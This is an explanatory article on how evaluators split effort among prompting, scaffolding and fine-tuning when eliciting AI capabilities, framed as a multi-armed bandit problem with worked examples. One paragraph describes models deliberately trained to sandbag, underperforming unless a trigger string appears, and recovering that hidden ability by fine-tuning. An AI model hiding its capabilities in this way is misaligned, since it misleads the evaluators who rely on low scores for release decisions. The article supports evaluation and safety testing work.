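# Dividing capability-elicitation effort among prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning as a bandit problem

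## Background: eliciting a capability, and the bandit problem

Capability elicitation is the work evaluators do to find out how well a trained AI model can perform a task, as opposed to how well it performs by default. They rewrite the model's instructions, build software around it or train it further, then test it again. Whether they work for the company that made the model, a government institute or an outside testing firm, evaluators are likely to run out of money, computing time or staff before they run out of ideas. Statisticians have long studied a similar problem, called the multi-armed bandit, in which someone must divide a limited number of trials among several options and can learn which is best only from the trials themselves.

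### Why a default score can understate a capability

A language model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, but also because it misread an ambiguous instruction, put a correct answer in a format that the grading program rejects, declined to answer, or used up its token allowance before finishing. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and the usual unit for billing.) The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed 6,390 records of test runs for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faulty tool use among the problems.

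The token limit alone can determine whether a model passes a test. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through The Last Ones, a simulated computer network it uses as a test. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, and those failures would have looked the same as those of a model that could not do the task at all.

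*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes a latent capability as one that may be "indistinguishable from an absent one" to anyone who looks only at demonstrated behaviour. Extra effort that yields no improvement is also ambiguous. If a score stays flat when the model gets more computing time, the extra time may be useless on that task, or, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, the rules of the test may leave the model no way to use it.

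This matters most when people rely on a low score, as developers do when they argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot do some dangerous thing. A high score shows that the model can do the task, provided it did not cheat, but a low score shows only that the model did not do it in that set-up, after that much effort by the evaluator.

OpenAI relied partly on such evidence in deciding to release gpt-oss, which came out in August 2025 with open weights. Anyone can download the numbers that make up an open-weight model and train it further, and nobody can recall the model after that. So before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and measured the result. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports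 that an internal advisory group concluded that even after this training the model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers that a model significantly adds to existing risks of severe harm. That conclusion depends on how good the elicitation was. If the team missed a better technique, somebody else could still find it, and might need very little data or computing to bring out a latent capability.

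### Three families of technique

Prompting changes only the text that the model receives. According to a comparison of developers' safety reports by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, Anthropic's staff tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, studied the cases where the model failed, and revised the prompts. Prompting mainly takes staff hours, because somebody has to read the failures and think of a better wording. Each new wording also needs a test run, which uses tokens. An evaluator can save hours by having another language model propose the rewordings, but this uses more tokens.

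Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a fixed workflow. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* illustrates its effect with SWE-bench, a set of tasks in which a model has to fix faults that users reported in real open-source software. The report compares the strongest model of the day in a very basic agent with the strongest combination of model and externally built scaffold. The better scaffolds reliably had higher average success rates, by almost 40% at the widest point in late 2024. The gap has narrowed since then, and AISI does not know whether scaffolds now matter less or scores are just close to the benchmark's maximum. The large initial expense is engineers' time. Tokens are the next expense, and they can add up because a scaffold that makes ten full attempts at each task costs about ten times as much to run as one that makes a single attempt.

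Fine-tuning continues the training, which changes the model itself. In the gpt-oss work, an expensive example, Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good marks. For biology, they gathered specialist question sets, some of which took expertise to assemble, and let the model use a web browser throughout. They had in mind an adversary who could spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing. Fine-tuning therefore needs training compute and labelled data (questions with known correct answers, or tasks with a reliable way of marking them), which the other families hardly use.

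Fine-tuning can take far fewer resources than that, though. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies models deliberately trained to underperform unless a particular string appears in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on a small number of correct demonstrations is a strong method for recovering the hidden ability in these models, and the study set aside only 400 multiple-choice questions for supervision and tuning. So fine-tuning isn't always a resource-intensive approach. The resources it takes depend on the recipe and on whether the evaluator has access to the model. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, partly because it often has no access to a fine-tuning service for the models it tests.

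The families also overlap in practice. For example, a model trained to use a browser needs one at test time, and providing it is a form of scaffolding.

### What evaluators are now asked to do

On 16 July 2025 AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which describes a checklist for its own teams. Some items are ordinary experimental practice, such as establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping tuning data separate from measurement data, and reporting negative as well as positive results so that colleagues do not repeat a dead end. Others concern craft, such as finding and fixing egregious failures, making sure that the model uses its tools properly, and "exhausting prompt techniques that could improve model performance". AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive items as norms that are still changing. Its account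 does not give a formula for dividing effort among prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, or define when a team has exhausted one of them.

The European Union's counterpart is *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the European Commission published six days earlier. Independent experts drafted it, and developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to providers of the most advanced models. In Appendix 3.2, signatories undertake to evaluate those models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques such as prompt engineering, scaffolding and fine-tuning to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the risk scenario under study, and match the tools and scaffolds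 people will use with the model.

The Code's glossary goes beyond that minimum by defining elicitation as work towards an accurate measurement of the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". Appendix 3.4 calls for adequate computing, staffing and engineering budgets, and gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Neither appendix has a formula for dividing that time among prompts, scaffolds and training runs.

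Developers differ greatly in what they disclose about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' reports with Appendix 3.2 and found that three of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, disclosed elicitation techniques.

The most recent guidance is more practical. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded. It also advises them to split their tasks into a development set, for choosing and improving techniques, and a test set, used only to measure the final choice. As a rule of thumb, the network, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, puts 70 to 80% of the tasks in the development set and 20 to 30% in the test set, with a handful more for early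 experiments. It counts tuning on the test tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. In discussing how to run evaluations in general, the network says that what evaluators with limited resources should prioritize is an open question.

### The multi-armed bandit

"One-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. Suppose a gambler has three of them to choose from and enough coins for 100 plays. Each machine returns either one coin or nothing, and each has its own fixed chance of paying, which the gambler does not know. If the chances are 30%, 50% and 60%, somebody who knew them would play the third machine every time and expect 60 coins back. The gambler can learn the chances only by playing, and each play used to test a worse machine leaves one fewer for the best one.

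Each machine is called an *arm*, a term that covers any option the player can choose. One play is a *pull*, and its result is the *reward*. *Exploration* means pulling an arm to learn about it, and *exploitation* means pulling the arm that looks best so far. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes the general problem as repeated choice from a predefined set of arms, with feedback that is partly random. The randomness makes the problem hard, because three plays would be enough to identify the best machine if each one always paid the same amount.

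A gambler can explore too much or too little. One who only explores, splitting the 100 plays evenly among the machines, can expect about 47 coins. One who tries each machine once and then stays with one that paid may miss the best machine. There is a 26% chance that the best machine pays nothing on its single trial while at least one other pays, in which case the gambler never returns to it.

A middle course is to play each machine ten times and put the remaining 70 coins into whichever is ahead. If that is the 60% machine, the expected total is about 56. But after only ten plays each, the 50% machine will have paid more often than the 60% one about a quarter of the time, and a gambler who then puts the remaining coins into it can expect a total of only about 49. Longer trials would make this mistake rarer but leave fewer coins to play on the chosen machine.

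The gambler can do better by reacting to results along the way. The 30% machine will usually look bad quite early, so the gambler can move its remaining trial plays to the other two, which are much harder to tell apart. A bandit algorithm is a rule for choosing the next arm to pull based on the results so far.

An evaluator's problem resembles the gambler's, with techniques as arms, units of effort as pulls and test scores as rewards. But the two problems differ in ways that may turn out to be serious. A scaffold tends to get better as engineers work on it, whereas a slot machine's odds stay the same however often somebody plays it. The evaluator also mostly wants to know the best that the model can do, rather than to collect a large total as the gambler does.

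Still, evaluators already make the gambler's decisions, usually by judgement. Wallace and colleagues put most of their effort into reinforcement learning. For cybersecurity they also looked briefly at scaffolding and at fine-tuning on worked examples, and found them minimally effective. They may well have been right, but a brief trial is weak evidence either way, just as a gambler learns little about a machine from two losing plays. It is hard to decide, from the scores so far and the remaining budget, which technique should get the next unit of effort and when to stop.

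## What counts as an arm, a unit of effort and a reward

Before using a bandit algorithm, an evaluator has to decide what counts as an arm, what one pull consists of, and which number to record as the reward. An arm could be a single configuration, such as one prompt, or a whole family of techniques, and this choice determines which question the search can answer.

### Configurations or families as arms

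An evaluator with 40 prompts and 200 development tasks would need 8,000 runs to test every prompt on every task. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) handles this problem by treating each candidate prompt as an arm. A pull runs the prompt on one randomly chosen example, and the prompt's average over the whole dataset is the unknown value that the search tries to estimate. A pull could also be a batch of ten tasks. In both cases, the search can drop weak prompts early and use more runs to tell the good ones apart.

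This version is close to the gambler's problem. A prompt doesn't improve with testing, so further pulls only make the estimate more precise. But the search can find only the best of the 40 prompts. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of bandit methods for prompts in general, which often assume a pool prepared in advance and so limit the discovery of new prompts. The evaluator also can't use such a search to decide whether to stop writing prompts and start building a scaffold.

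The evaluator can treat each family of methods (prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning) as an arm. A pull is one more attempt at improvement within the family, such as writing another prompt, adding a tool to the scaffold or trying another training recipe, followed by a test of the result. Each of these pulls takes much more effort than a single-task pull. An evaluator who could run thousands of single-task pulls may be able to run only a few dozen attempts at improvement, which gives the algorithm far less data to learn from.

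*Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (Ashizawa, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit to choose how to improve a prompt. Eleven of its arms are strategies such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving the model an expert role or shortening the text. A twelfth arm applies no strategy, because any of the strategies can make a prompt worse on some models and tasks. When the algorithm picks a strategy, a language model uses it to rewrite a prompt, and the new version is tested on 50 development examples. The reward is 1 if the new version scores higher than all its parent prompts, and 0 otherwise.

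There are other ways to define the reward. Suppose three successive prompts score 40, 55 and 48. Recording the latest score gives 40, 55 and 48, which shows how much the attempts vary. Recording the best score so far gives 40, 55 and 55, which fits the aim better because an evaluator would keep the prompt that scored 55. Recording only whether each attempt beat the previous best gives a success and then a failure, but loses the size of the 15-point gain. Under any definition, the scores have to come from the development set, since tuning on the test tasks would inflate the final measurement.

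### The nested version

Researchers who automate machine learning have long had to choose a method and tune it at the same time. In *Auto-WEKA*, Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012) named this the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization problem, or CASH. Their software chose among 39 classification algorithms. Most of these have hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the number of neurons in a network. Comparing the algorithms at fixed settings can be misleading because a good algorithm may perform poorly until somebody tunes it, just as a default score can understate a language model's capability.

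Auto-WEKA treats the choice of algorithm as one more setting and searches over all the settings together. The settings form a tree with the choice of algorithm at the root, and each algorithm's own settings matter only when that algorithm is selected. *Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) instead splits the search into two levels, where the upper level picks an algorithm and the lower level tunes it.

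For elicitation, let *i* be a family, *C<sub>i</sub>* the set of configurations in it, and *S*(*i*, *c*) the score of configuration *c*. The two-level problem is then

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; S(i, c_i^*), \qquad \text{where} \quad c_i^* = \arg\max_{c \in C_i} \; S(i, c).$$

The right-hand part finds the best configuration inside each family. The left-hand part picks the family whose best configuration scores highest. (The machine-learning papers minimise an error instead of maximising a score, which comes to the same thing.)

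Nobody knows the best configuration in a family before searching for it, so the upper level allocates the lower-level search one step at a time. In Li and colleagues' version, an arm is the whole process of tuning one algorithm, a pull runs one more tuning trial, and the reward is the best validation score so far.

Splitting the search keeps each lower-level search small. On one dataset, with 500 trials, Li and colleagues increased the number of candidate algorithms from 1 to 16. The accuracy of a single joint search fell from 95.02% to 93.63%, while their two-level method stayed at 95.02%. The gap is small, but their method also had the best validation accuracy on 26 of 30 datasets.

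The formula compares the best configuration in each family, and the family that wins may not have the highest average. Four scaffold designs might score 20 and a fifth 70, for an average of 30, while every prompt scores about 50. Scaffolding is still the better family for an evaluator who wants to know the most the model can do. Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025) made this point about machine-learning algorithms in *Put CASH on Bandits* and designed a bandit algorithm, MaxUCB, around it.

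In ordinary CASH, the lower level only adjusts hyperparameters. *In-Context Decision Making for Optimizing Complex AutoML Pipelines* (Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger, 2025) extends this to CASH+, in which the lower level can be any procedure that improves a model step by step, including fine-tuning and ensembling (combining the predictions of several models). In the formula, a state *s* that the procedure has reached, such as the model after three rounds of fine-tuning, replaces the configuration *c*.

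A single joint search is no longer an option here, because the methods don't share a search space. Fine-tuning a neural network has a huge one, and ensembling may not have a well-defined one. Prompts, scaffolds and training runs don't share one either. The two-level version needs only a way to spend one more unit of effort on each family and a score afterwards.

CASH+ is therefore the closest existing definition of the evaluator's problem. But Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger tested PS-PFN, their algorithm for it, on prediction from tabular data, so using CASH+ to divide effort among prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning relies on analogy.

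### When pulls cost different amounts

Every play in the gambler's problem costs one coin. In elicitation, a new prompt may take minutes to write and test, while a training run may take days and needs data before it can produce its first score. Elicitation also uses both computing time and staff hours, and spare computing time can't be turned into staff hours at short notice.

In *Learning with a Budget*, Li and Cheung (2026) study best-arm identification, where only the final choice of arm matters, with several limited resources. Each pull yields a reward and uses some amount of each resource, and the search must stay within every budget. An evaluator with 100 staff hours and 500 GPU hours doesn't need an exchange rate between them. If training uses up the GPU hours, the remaining staff hours can still go to techniques that don't need GPUs.

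In this model, the effort needed to pull an arm follows the same probability distribution every time, which leaves out the extra work of getting started. Suppose gathering training data takes eight days and each training run takes two. The first score then takes ten days, and each later score takes two. Many bandit algorithms begin by pulling every arm once, which would commit the evaluator to those ten days before comparing anything.

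The time spent gathering data before the first training run can also distort later decisions. Li and colleagues' cost-aware algorithm estimates how many more trials an arm could have by dividing the remaining time by the average time per trial so far. With six days left after the first training run, it would estimate 0.6 of a trial, although there is time for three, because the average includes the data gathering. An evaluator can avoid this error by counting the data gathering separately, as a one-time step.

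When arms take different amounts of effort, a common approach is to divide each arm's expected gain by the effort it takes and pull the arm with the highest ratio. This makes sense when rewards add up. For example, a slot machine that returns an average of one coin per one-minute play yields about 60 coins an hour, while one that returns an average of five coins per ten-minute play yields about 30.

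The same rule can fail badly when only the best result counts. Suppose an evaluator has 40 hours left and a best score of 40. A new prompt takes one hour and has an even chance of scoring 40 or 42. A training run takes all 40 hours and has an even chance of leaving the best score at 40 or raising it to 70. The prompt's expected gain is 1 point per hour, and the training run's is 15 points in total, or 0.375 points per hour. An evaluator following the rule therefore tries the prompt, which leaves too little time for the training run. Writing prompts for all 40 hours would almost certainly end with a best score of 42, whereas the training run would have given an expected score of 55.

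The mistake comes from counting small gains as if they would add up. *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proves with a similar example that the ratio rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best possible plan. It also proves that a rule can do arbitrarily badly if it looks only at expected gain and ignores how much of the budget each trial uses. When small trials are nearly as promising as a large one, such a rule will spend the whole budget on the large trial, even though many small ones would have done better.

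One alternative comes from Pandora's Box, a puzzle in economics. Each closed box has a known opening cost and a known distribution of possible prizes. The player can open any number of boxes but keeps only the best prize. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo et al., 2024) adapts the known solution to searches like the evaluator's. For each option, the player calculates the threshold *g* at which the expected gain above *g* equals the cost of trying the option. The player then tries the option with the highest threshold, and stops when the best result so far is at least as high as every remaining threshold.

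To apply this, the evaluator has to convert time into points. If an hour is worth 0.1 points, the training run takes 4 points' worth of time, and its threshold is 62, because half of (70 − 62) is 4. A prompt takes 0.1 points' worth of time and has a threshold of 41.8, so the evaluator should try training first. If an hour is worth 0.4 points, the thresholds become 39 for training and 41.2 for prompting, so prompting comes first. The ratio rule gives the same order whatever an hour is worth.

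The ratio rule still works well on many practical problems, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, and accounting for cost more carefully doesn't always help. Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger tried predicting the best score each arm could reach with the remaining budget. Their cost-aware algorithms fitted in about 3 to 17% more pulls on average, but the final results did not consistently improve and sometimes got worse. Extra pulls help little if the arms that use the least budget also perform poorly.

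If the arms are finished configurations, the costs are only those of testing, and there is a more precise answer. Kanarios, Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification*, ask how cheaply somebody can find the better of two arms when the testing cost doesn't affect the arm's value afterwards. With average scores μ₁ and μ₂, testing costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ per pull, a standard deviation of 1 in the scores and a small permitted chance of error δ, the expected cost is at least about

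$$\frac{2\,(\sqrt{c_1}+\sqrt{c_2})^2}{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The evaluator reaches this minimum by making the number of pulls of each arm inversely proportional to the square root of its cost per pull. If one scaffold costs ten times as much to test as another, it should get about a third as many test tasks, which makes the total bill about a fifth lower than if both got the same number.

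### When techniques interact

So far, work on one arm has not affected the rewards of the others. Xie and colleagues' thresholds are provably optimal only when the options are independent, and the two-level version of CASH+ lets each method improve separately. But an evaluator can use a prompt, a scaffold and a fine-tuned model together, and usually wants the best combination.

The invented scores below show what can go wrong. The evaluator can use the original prompt or alternative A or B, and can leave the model untrained or use training recipe X or Y.

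| | No further training | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 30 | 45 | 41 |
| Prompt A | 42 | 47 | 50 |
| Prompt B | 36 | 52 | 58 |

Prompt A is the best prompt for the model before fine-tuning, and recipe X is the best recipe with the original prompt. Together they score 47. The best pair is prompt B with recipe Y, at 58, although neither ranks first when tested separately. This could happen if prompt A mainly explained the answer format, which training with recipe Y also teaches, while prompt B required a long chain of reasoning that the model could carry out only after training.

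How well a prompt works depends on the model. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, a prompt tuned for Google's Gemini cut the score of Qwen3-8B, a smaller open-weight model, from 50.74 to 23.64. A prompt tuned for Qwen3-8B raised the score from 50.74 to 52.28. The two models are unrelated, though, and usually a model changes less than that when it is fine-tuned. Prompts also sometimes transfer well. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that a prompt optimised on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.49% to 17.59%. Because either outcome is possible, an evaluator has to test the prompts again after fine-tuning.

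Work on one family can also make work on another possible. In *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) fine-tuned small models on the models' own correct answers. With its original prompt, Llama 2 got too few answers right on a flower-classification task to supply any training set. After the researchers improved the prompt, the model produced enough correct answers for training, so pulls on the prompting arm had made the fine-tuning arm available.

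The most thorough remedy is to make every combination an arm. An evaluator with 20 prompts, 10 scaffolds and 5 training recipes has 35 arms if each option is a separate arm, but 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 if each combination is. Doubling each list gives 70 separate arms and 8,000 combinations. A bandit algorithm can abandon poor combinations early, but trying each of the 1,000 on even one task takes 1,000 runs.

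The number of training runs depends on how the fine-tuning recipes work. If they don't use the prompt and scaffold, five trained models are enough for all 1,000 combinations. If the model trains while using a particular prompt and scaffold, each combination needs its own training run, which is infeasible for most evaluators.

Working in a fixed order takes far fewer tests. The evaluator picks the best of the 20 prompts, then the best of the 10 scaffolds with that prompt, then the best of the 5 recipes with both, for a total of 35 tests. But this can miss the best combination. In the table, choosing the prompt first leads to prompt A and then recipe Y, which score 50, while choosing the recipe first leads to recipe X and then prompt B, which score 52.

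Neither training first nor improving the prompts first is reliably better. With the Mistral model, Soylu and colleagues got 66.7% on flower classification by training first and 30.7% by improving the prompts first, but on questions that required several searches, improving the prompts first did slightly better. The flower test had only 50 examples, so the exact percentages are imprecise, though the gap between them is large.

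Retesting earlier choices after making later ones is a compromise. An evaluator who has reached prompt A and recipe Y in the table, and then tests the prompts again on the newly trained model, will find that prompt B scores 58. This takes seven of the nine possible tests, which is a small saving here but a large one with longer lists. The search can still get stuck at a combination that no single change improves, even if changing two things at once would. Carrying forward two or three good prompts instead of one lowers that risk but requires more tests.

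*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as a function of the model and scaffold together, and alternates between short periods of training the model and searching for a scaffold. This scored 5 percentage points higher on search-based questions and 9 points higher on mathematics than finishing all the training before searching for a scaffold.

For an evaluator who works this way, an arm means "try to improve the prompt, given the current scaffold and model", and likewise for scaffolding and fine-tuning. The reward is the gain in the combination's score. Pulling one arm can then change what the others would yield. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues found that searching for a better scaffold achieved almost nothing at first, but the same search began to work once they had trained the model a little. An evaluator who gave up on scaffolding after the early failures would have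 been relying on results that the training had made out of date. Standard bandit guarantees assume that pulling one arm doesn't change the others, so they don't cover this case.

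## Which goal the search should have

A bandit algorithm's guarantees also depend on the goal of the search. Researchers have studied three main goals, and an algorithm that does well on one can waste effort on another.

### Three goals

Most of the classic theory is about *cumulative regret*, the total score that a player loses during the search by not always choosing the best arm. If arm *i* has average score μ<sub>i</sub>, the best arm has average μ\*, and the player pulls arm *I<sub>t</sub>* at step *t*, the cumulative regret after *T* pulls is

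$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}\right).$$

The gambler who splits 100 plays evenly among the 30%, 50% and 60% machines expects about 47 coins instead of 60, a cumulative regret of about 13.

Under the second goal, the plays themselves don't count. The player explores for *T* pulls and then recommends one arm, *J*. The only loss is the gap between that arm and the best one, which is the *simple regret*:

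$$r_T = \mu^* - \mu_J.$$

If the gambler recommends the 60% machine, the simple regret is zero, no matter how few coins the 100 plays returned. Recommending the 50% machine gives a simple regret of 0.1 coins per play. *Best-arm identification* is a stricter version that counts only whether *J* is the best arm, so recommending the 50% machine is as bad as recommending the 30% one.

The third goal is the highest single score seen during the search. If *X<sub>t</sub>* is the score at step *t*, the player tries to maximise

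$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{t \le T} X_t\right].$$

Researchers call a problem with this goal a *max k-armed bandit*, where *k* is the number of arms. The goal would be pointless for these slot machines, because almost any series of plays on any of them wins at least one coin. The goal matters when results from the same arm can vary widely in quality, as they can in a series of training runs.

### What an evaluator reports

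An evaluator reports the model's score with the best set-up the team found, not the total across every set-up it tried. Testing a prompt uses tokens and staff time whether it scores 5% or 60%, and a low score does no further harm.

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. When doctors test treatments on severely ill patients, every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it, so cumulative regret matters. Elicitation is much more like the other trial, in which a company testing formulas for a skin cream can try many bad ones because only the formula it sells will matter.

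The classic trade-off between exploration and exploitation therefore doesn't quite fit. An evaluator should still put more effort into promising options, but only because results there are more likely to change the final choice. Once one prompt is clearly ahead, testing it again achieves little, whereas a gambler in the same position would put every remaining coin into the leading machine.

In *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024), Shi, Yang and colleagues make this argument about choosing a prompt from a fixed pool. They criticise earlier work, including *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, for using algorithms designed to keep cumulative regret low.

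### Why low cumulative regret has a price

The best-known algorithms of that kind use an upper confidence bound, or UCB. After pulling every arm once, a UCB algorithm always pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_i}},$$

where μ̂<sub>i</sub> is the arm's average score so far, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times the player has pulled it, and α is a setting that controls how much the algorithm explores. The second term is a bonus for arms with few pulls. It brings the algorithm back to arms that look poor, but more and more rarely, so the number of pulls they get grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

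Bubeck and colleagues proved that this economy has a price when the search ends. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a short form of the result:

$$r_T \ge e^{-C R_T} \quad \text{for some constant } C > 0.$$

The best algorithms hold cumulative regret to about log *T*. Putting that into the formula shows that their simple regret can fall no faster than a power of *T*. If the player instead splits the pulls equally, cumulative regret grows in proportion to *T*, but simple regret falls exponentially. (The full theorem is about three or more arms that pay 0 or 1 with different probabilities. It allows for algorithms that do well by luck because the best arm happens to come first in their list.)

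An algorithm with low cumulative regret can miss the best arm if that arm starts badly. Suppose the best arm succeeds 60% of the time but begins with a run of failures. The algorithm might then try it perhaps 5 times in a search of 100 pulls, or 9 times in a search of 10,000. The chance that all 5 pulls fail is about 1%, and the chance that all 9 fail is about 0.03%. Making the search 100 times longer therefore reduces the risk only about fortyfold. An equal split among three arms would give the best arm 33 pulls in the small search and 3,333 in the large one, which makes a misleading record practically impossible.

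Bubeck and colleagues stress that the theorem describes very large budgets, so it doesn't imply that evaluators should split their effort equally. In their simulations with 20 arms, UCB had lower simple regret than an equal split at moderate budgets, because the equal split kept testing arms that were clearly bad. An evaluator with 40 prompts and a few hundred runs may well be in that range, which weakens Shi and colleagues' criticism of UCB for small searches. The evaluator should still judge an algorithm by its final recommendation.

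### When the average is misleading

Suppose an evaluator makes five attempts in each of two families, with these scores:

| Family | Scores | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 52, 55, 54, 53, 56 | 54 | 56 |
| Fine-tuning | 31, 44, 38, 68, 29 | 42 | 68 |

The evaluator wants the training recipe that scored 68, but an algorithm that minimises cumulative regret would shift effort towards prompting. So would one for best-arm identification, because the theory normally defines the best arm as the one with the highest average.

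The right goal therefore depends on what the arms are. Best-arm identification fits well if each arm is a finished prompt, because the evaluator wants to know the prompt's average over many tasks. If each arm is instead a family of configurations, its average mostly reflects configurations the evaluator will discard, so best-arm identification fits poorly. Rezaei Balef and colleagues reject it for the same reason in CASH, the joint choice and tuning of a machine-learning algorithm.

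The better family can also change with the number of attempts left. *Cascaded Algorithm-Selection and Hyper-Parameter Optimization with Extreme-Region Upper Confidence Bound Bandit* (Hu, Yu and Liao, 2019) tests its algorithm on seven arms with normally distributed scores. One arm has an average of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.01, while another has an average of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.07. With two pulls, the expected best score is 0.896 for the first arm and 0.879 for the second. With three pulls they are about equal, and with ten the first arm's expected best is 0.905 and the second's is 0.948. An evaluator should therefore prefer the reliable family with time for only two more attempts and the variable one with time for ten.

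But the spread has to come from real differences between configurations, not from noisy tests. If 20 prompts would all get 50% of questions right in the long run, and the evaluator tests each on 50 different questions, the luckiest one will score about 63% on average. An algorithm that looks only for the highest observed score would favor that prompt, even though it is no better than the others. The evaluator therefore has to retest the leaders on fresh tasks before choosing a final configuration, which is again best-arm identification.

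### The max k-armed bandit and an impossibility result

Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017), in *Max K-armed bandit*, trace the problem to a 2005 paper by Cicirello and Smith. Regret here usually means the gap between the player's highest expected score and that of somebody who knows the best single arm and pulls nothing else:

$$\max_{i \le k} \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{t \le T} X_{i,t}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{t \le T} X_{I_t,t}\right].$$

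Many algorithms for the problem assume heavy-tailed rewards, in which a few results are far larger than the others. This assumption is common in models of extreme financial losses, but it doesn't fit test scores, which can't go above 100%.

*No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2015) examines what an algorithm can guarantee without such assumptions, and finds that even comparing it with a single best arm is questionable. In an example adapted from the paper, arm A always scores 50, and arm B scores 100 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. With two pulls, the expected best score is 50 from A alone, about 44 from B alone, and 62.5 from one pull of each.

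Their main theorem shows that every algorithm has some set of *k* arms on which it repeatedly needs close to *k* × *T* pulls to do as well as *T* pulls of the best single arm, however large *T* becomes. An equal split does no worse than that, because it gives the best arm *T* of the *k* × *T* pulls. So, without some assumption about the scores, no algorithm can guarantee more than an equal split does.

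The proof uses arms on which nearly every pull returns the worst possible score. Each arm also has a few much better results, and better results are rarer. These results are assigned to arms at random, so finding a good one in one arm gives no information about where the next, even better one is.

The theorem is less discouraging when there are few arms. With three families, an evaluator who divides attempts equally needs at most three times as many as one who knew the best single family from the start, provided that each attempt takes the same effort and work on one family doesn't affect the others. No algorithm could improve on an equal split by more than this factor, because tripling the attempts and dividing them equally gives every family at least as many as the algorithm could have given it. With 40 arms, the factor could be 40.

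Nishihara and colleagues warn against concluding that no algorithm can do better in practice. They expect real tuning problems to have helpful structure, but leave open which assumptions about that structure would be realistic.

To answer that question, Rezaei Balef and colleagues examined the scores that automatic tuning produced for each type of machine-learning model on four benchmarks of tabular data, typically over 200 steps and 32 repetitions. The scores clustered just below an upper limit, with a long tail of poor results. Many settings of a model work almost equally well, so a search soon finds several near the top. The ranking of the good models also changed little during tuning.

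An upper limit alone would not be enough to escape the theorem. Achab and colleagues describe it as a result about unbounded rewards, but the scores in Nishihara and colleagues' construction all lie between 0 and 1. The bunching makes the difference. Let *b* be the highest score an arm can produce, and let *G*(*b* − ε) be the probability that one pull comes within ε of it. Rezaei Balef and colleagues describe the bunching with two constants, *L* and *U*:

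$$L\varepsilon \le G(b-\varepsilon) \le U\varepsilon.$$

If scores run from 0 to 1 and *L* is 1, at least 5% of attempts come within 0.05 of the arm's maximum, so twenty independent attempts have at least a 64% chance of including one that close. If *L* is 0.1, the share could be as low as 0.5%, which would lower the chance to about 10%. In the benchmarks, *L* was mostly above 1. In heavy-tailed distributions *L* is close to 0, and Rezaei Balef and colleagues argue that the impossibility result depends on similarly extreme values.

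### MaxUCB

When scores bunch near the maximum, a few pulls show roughly how good an arm can get. MaxUCB, Rezaei Balef and colleagues' algorithm, relies on this. It pulls each arm once, and then always pulls the arm with the highest index

$$\text{highest score so far from arm } i \; + \; \left(\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_i}\right)^2.$$

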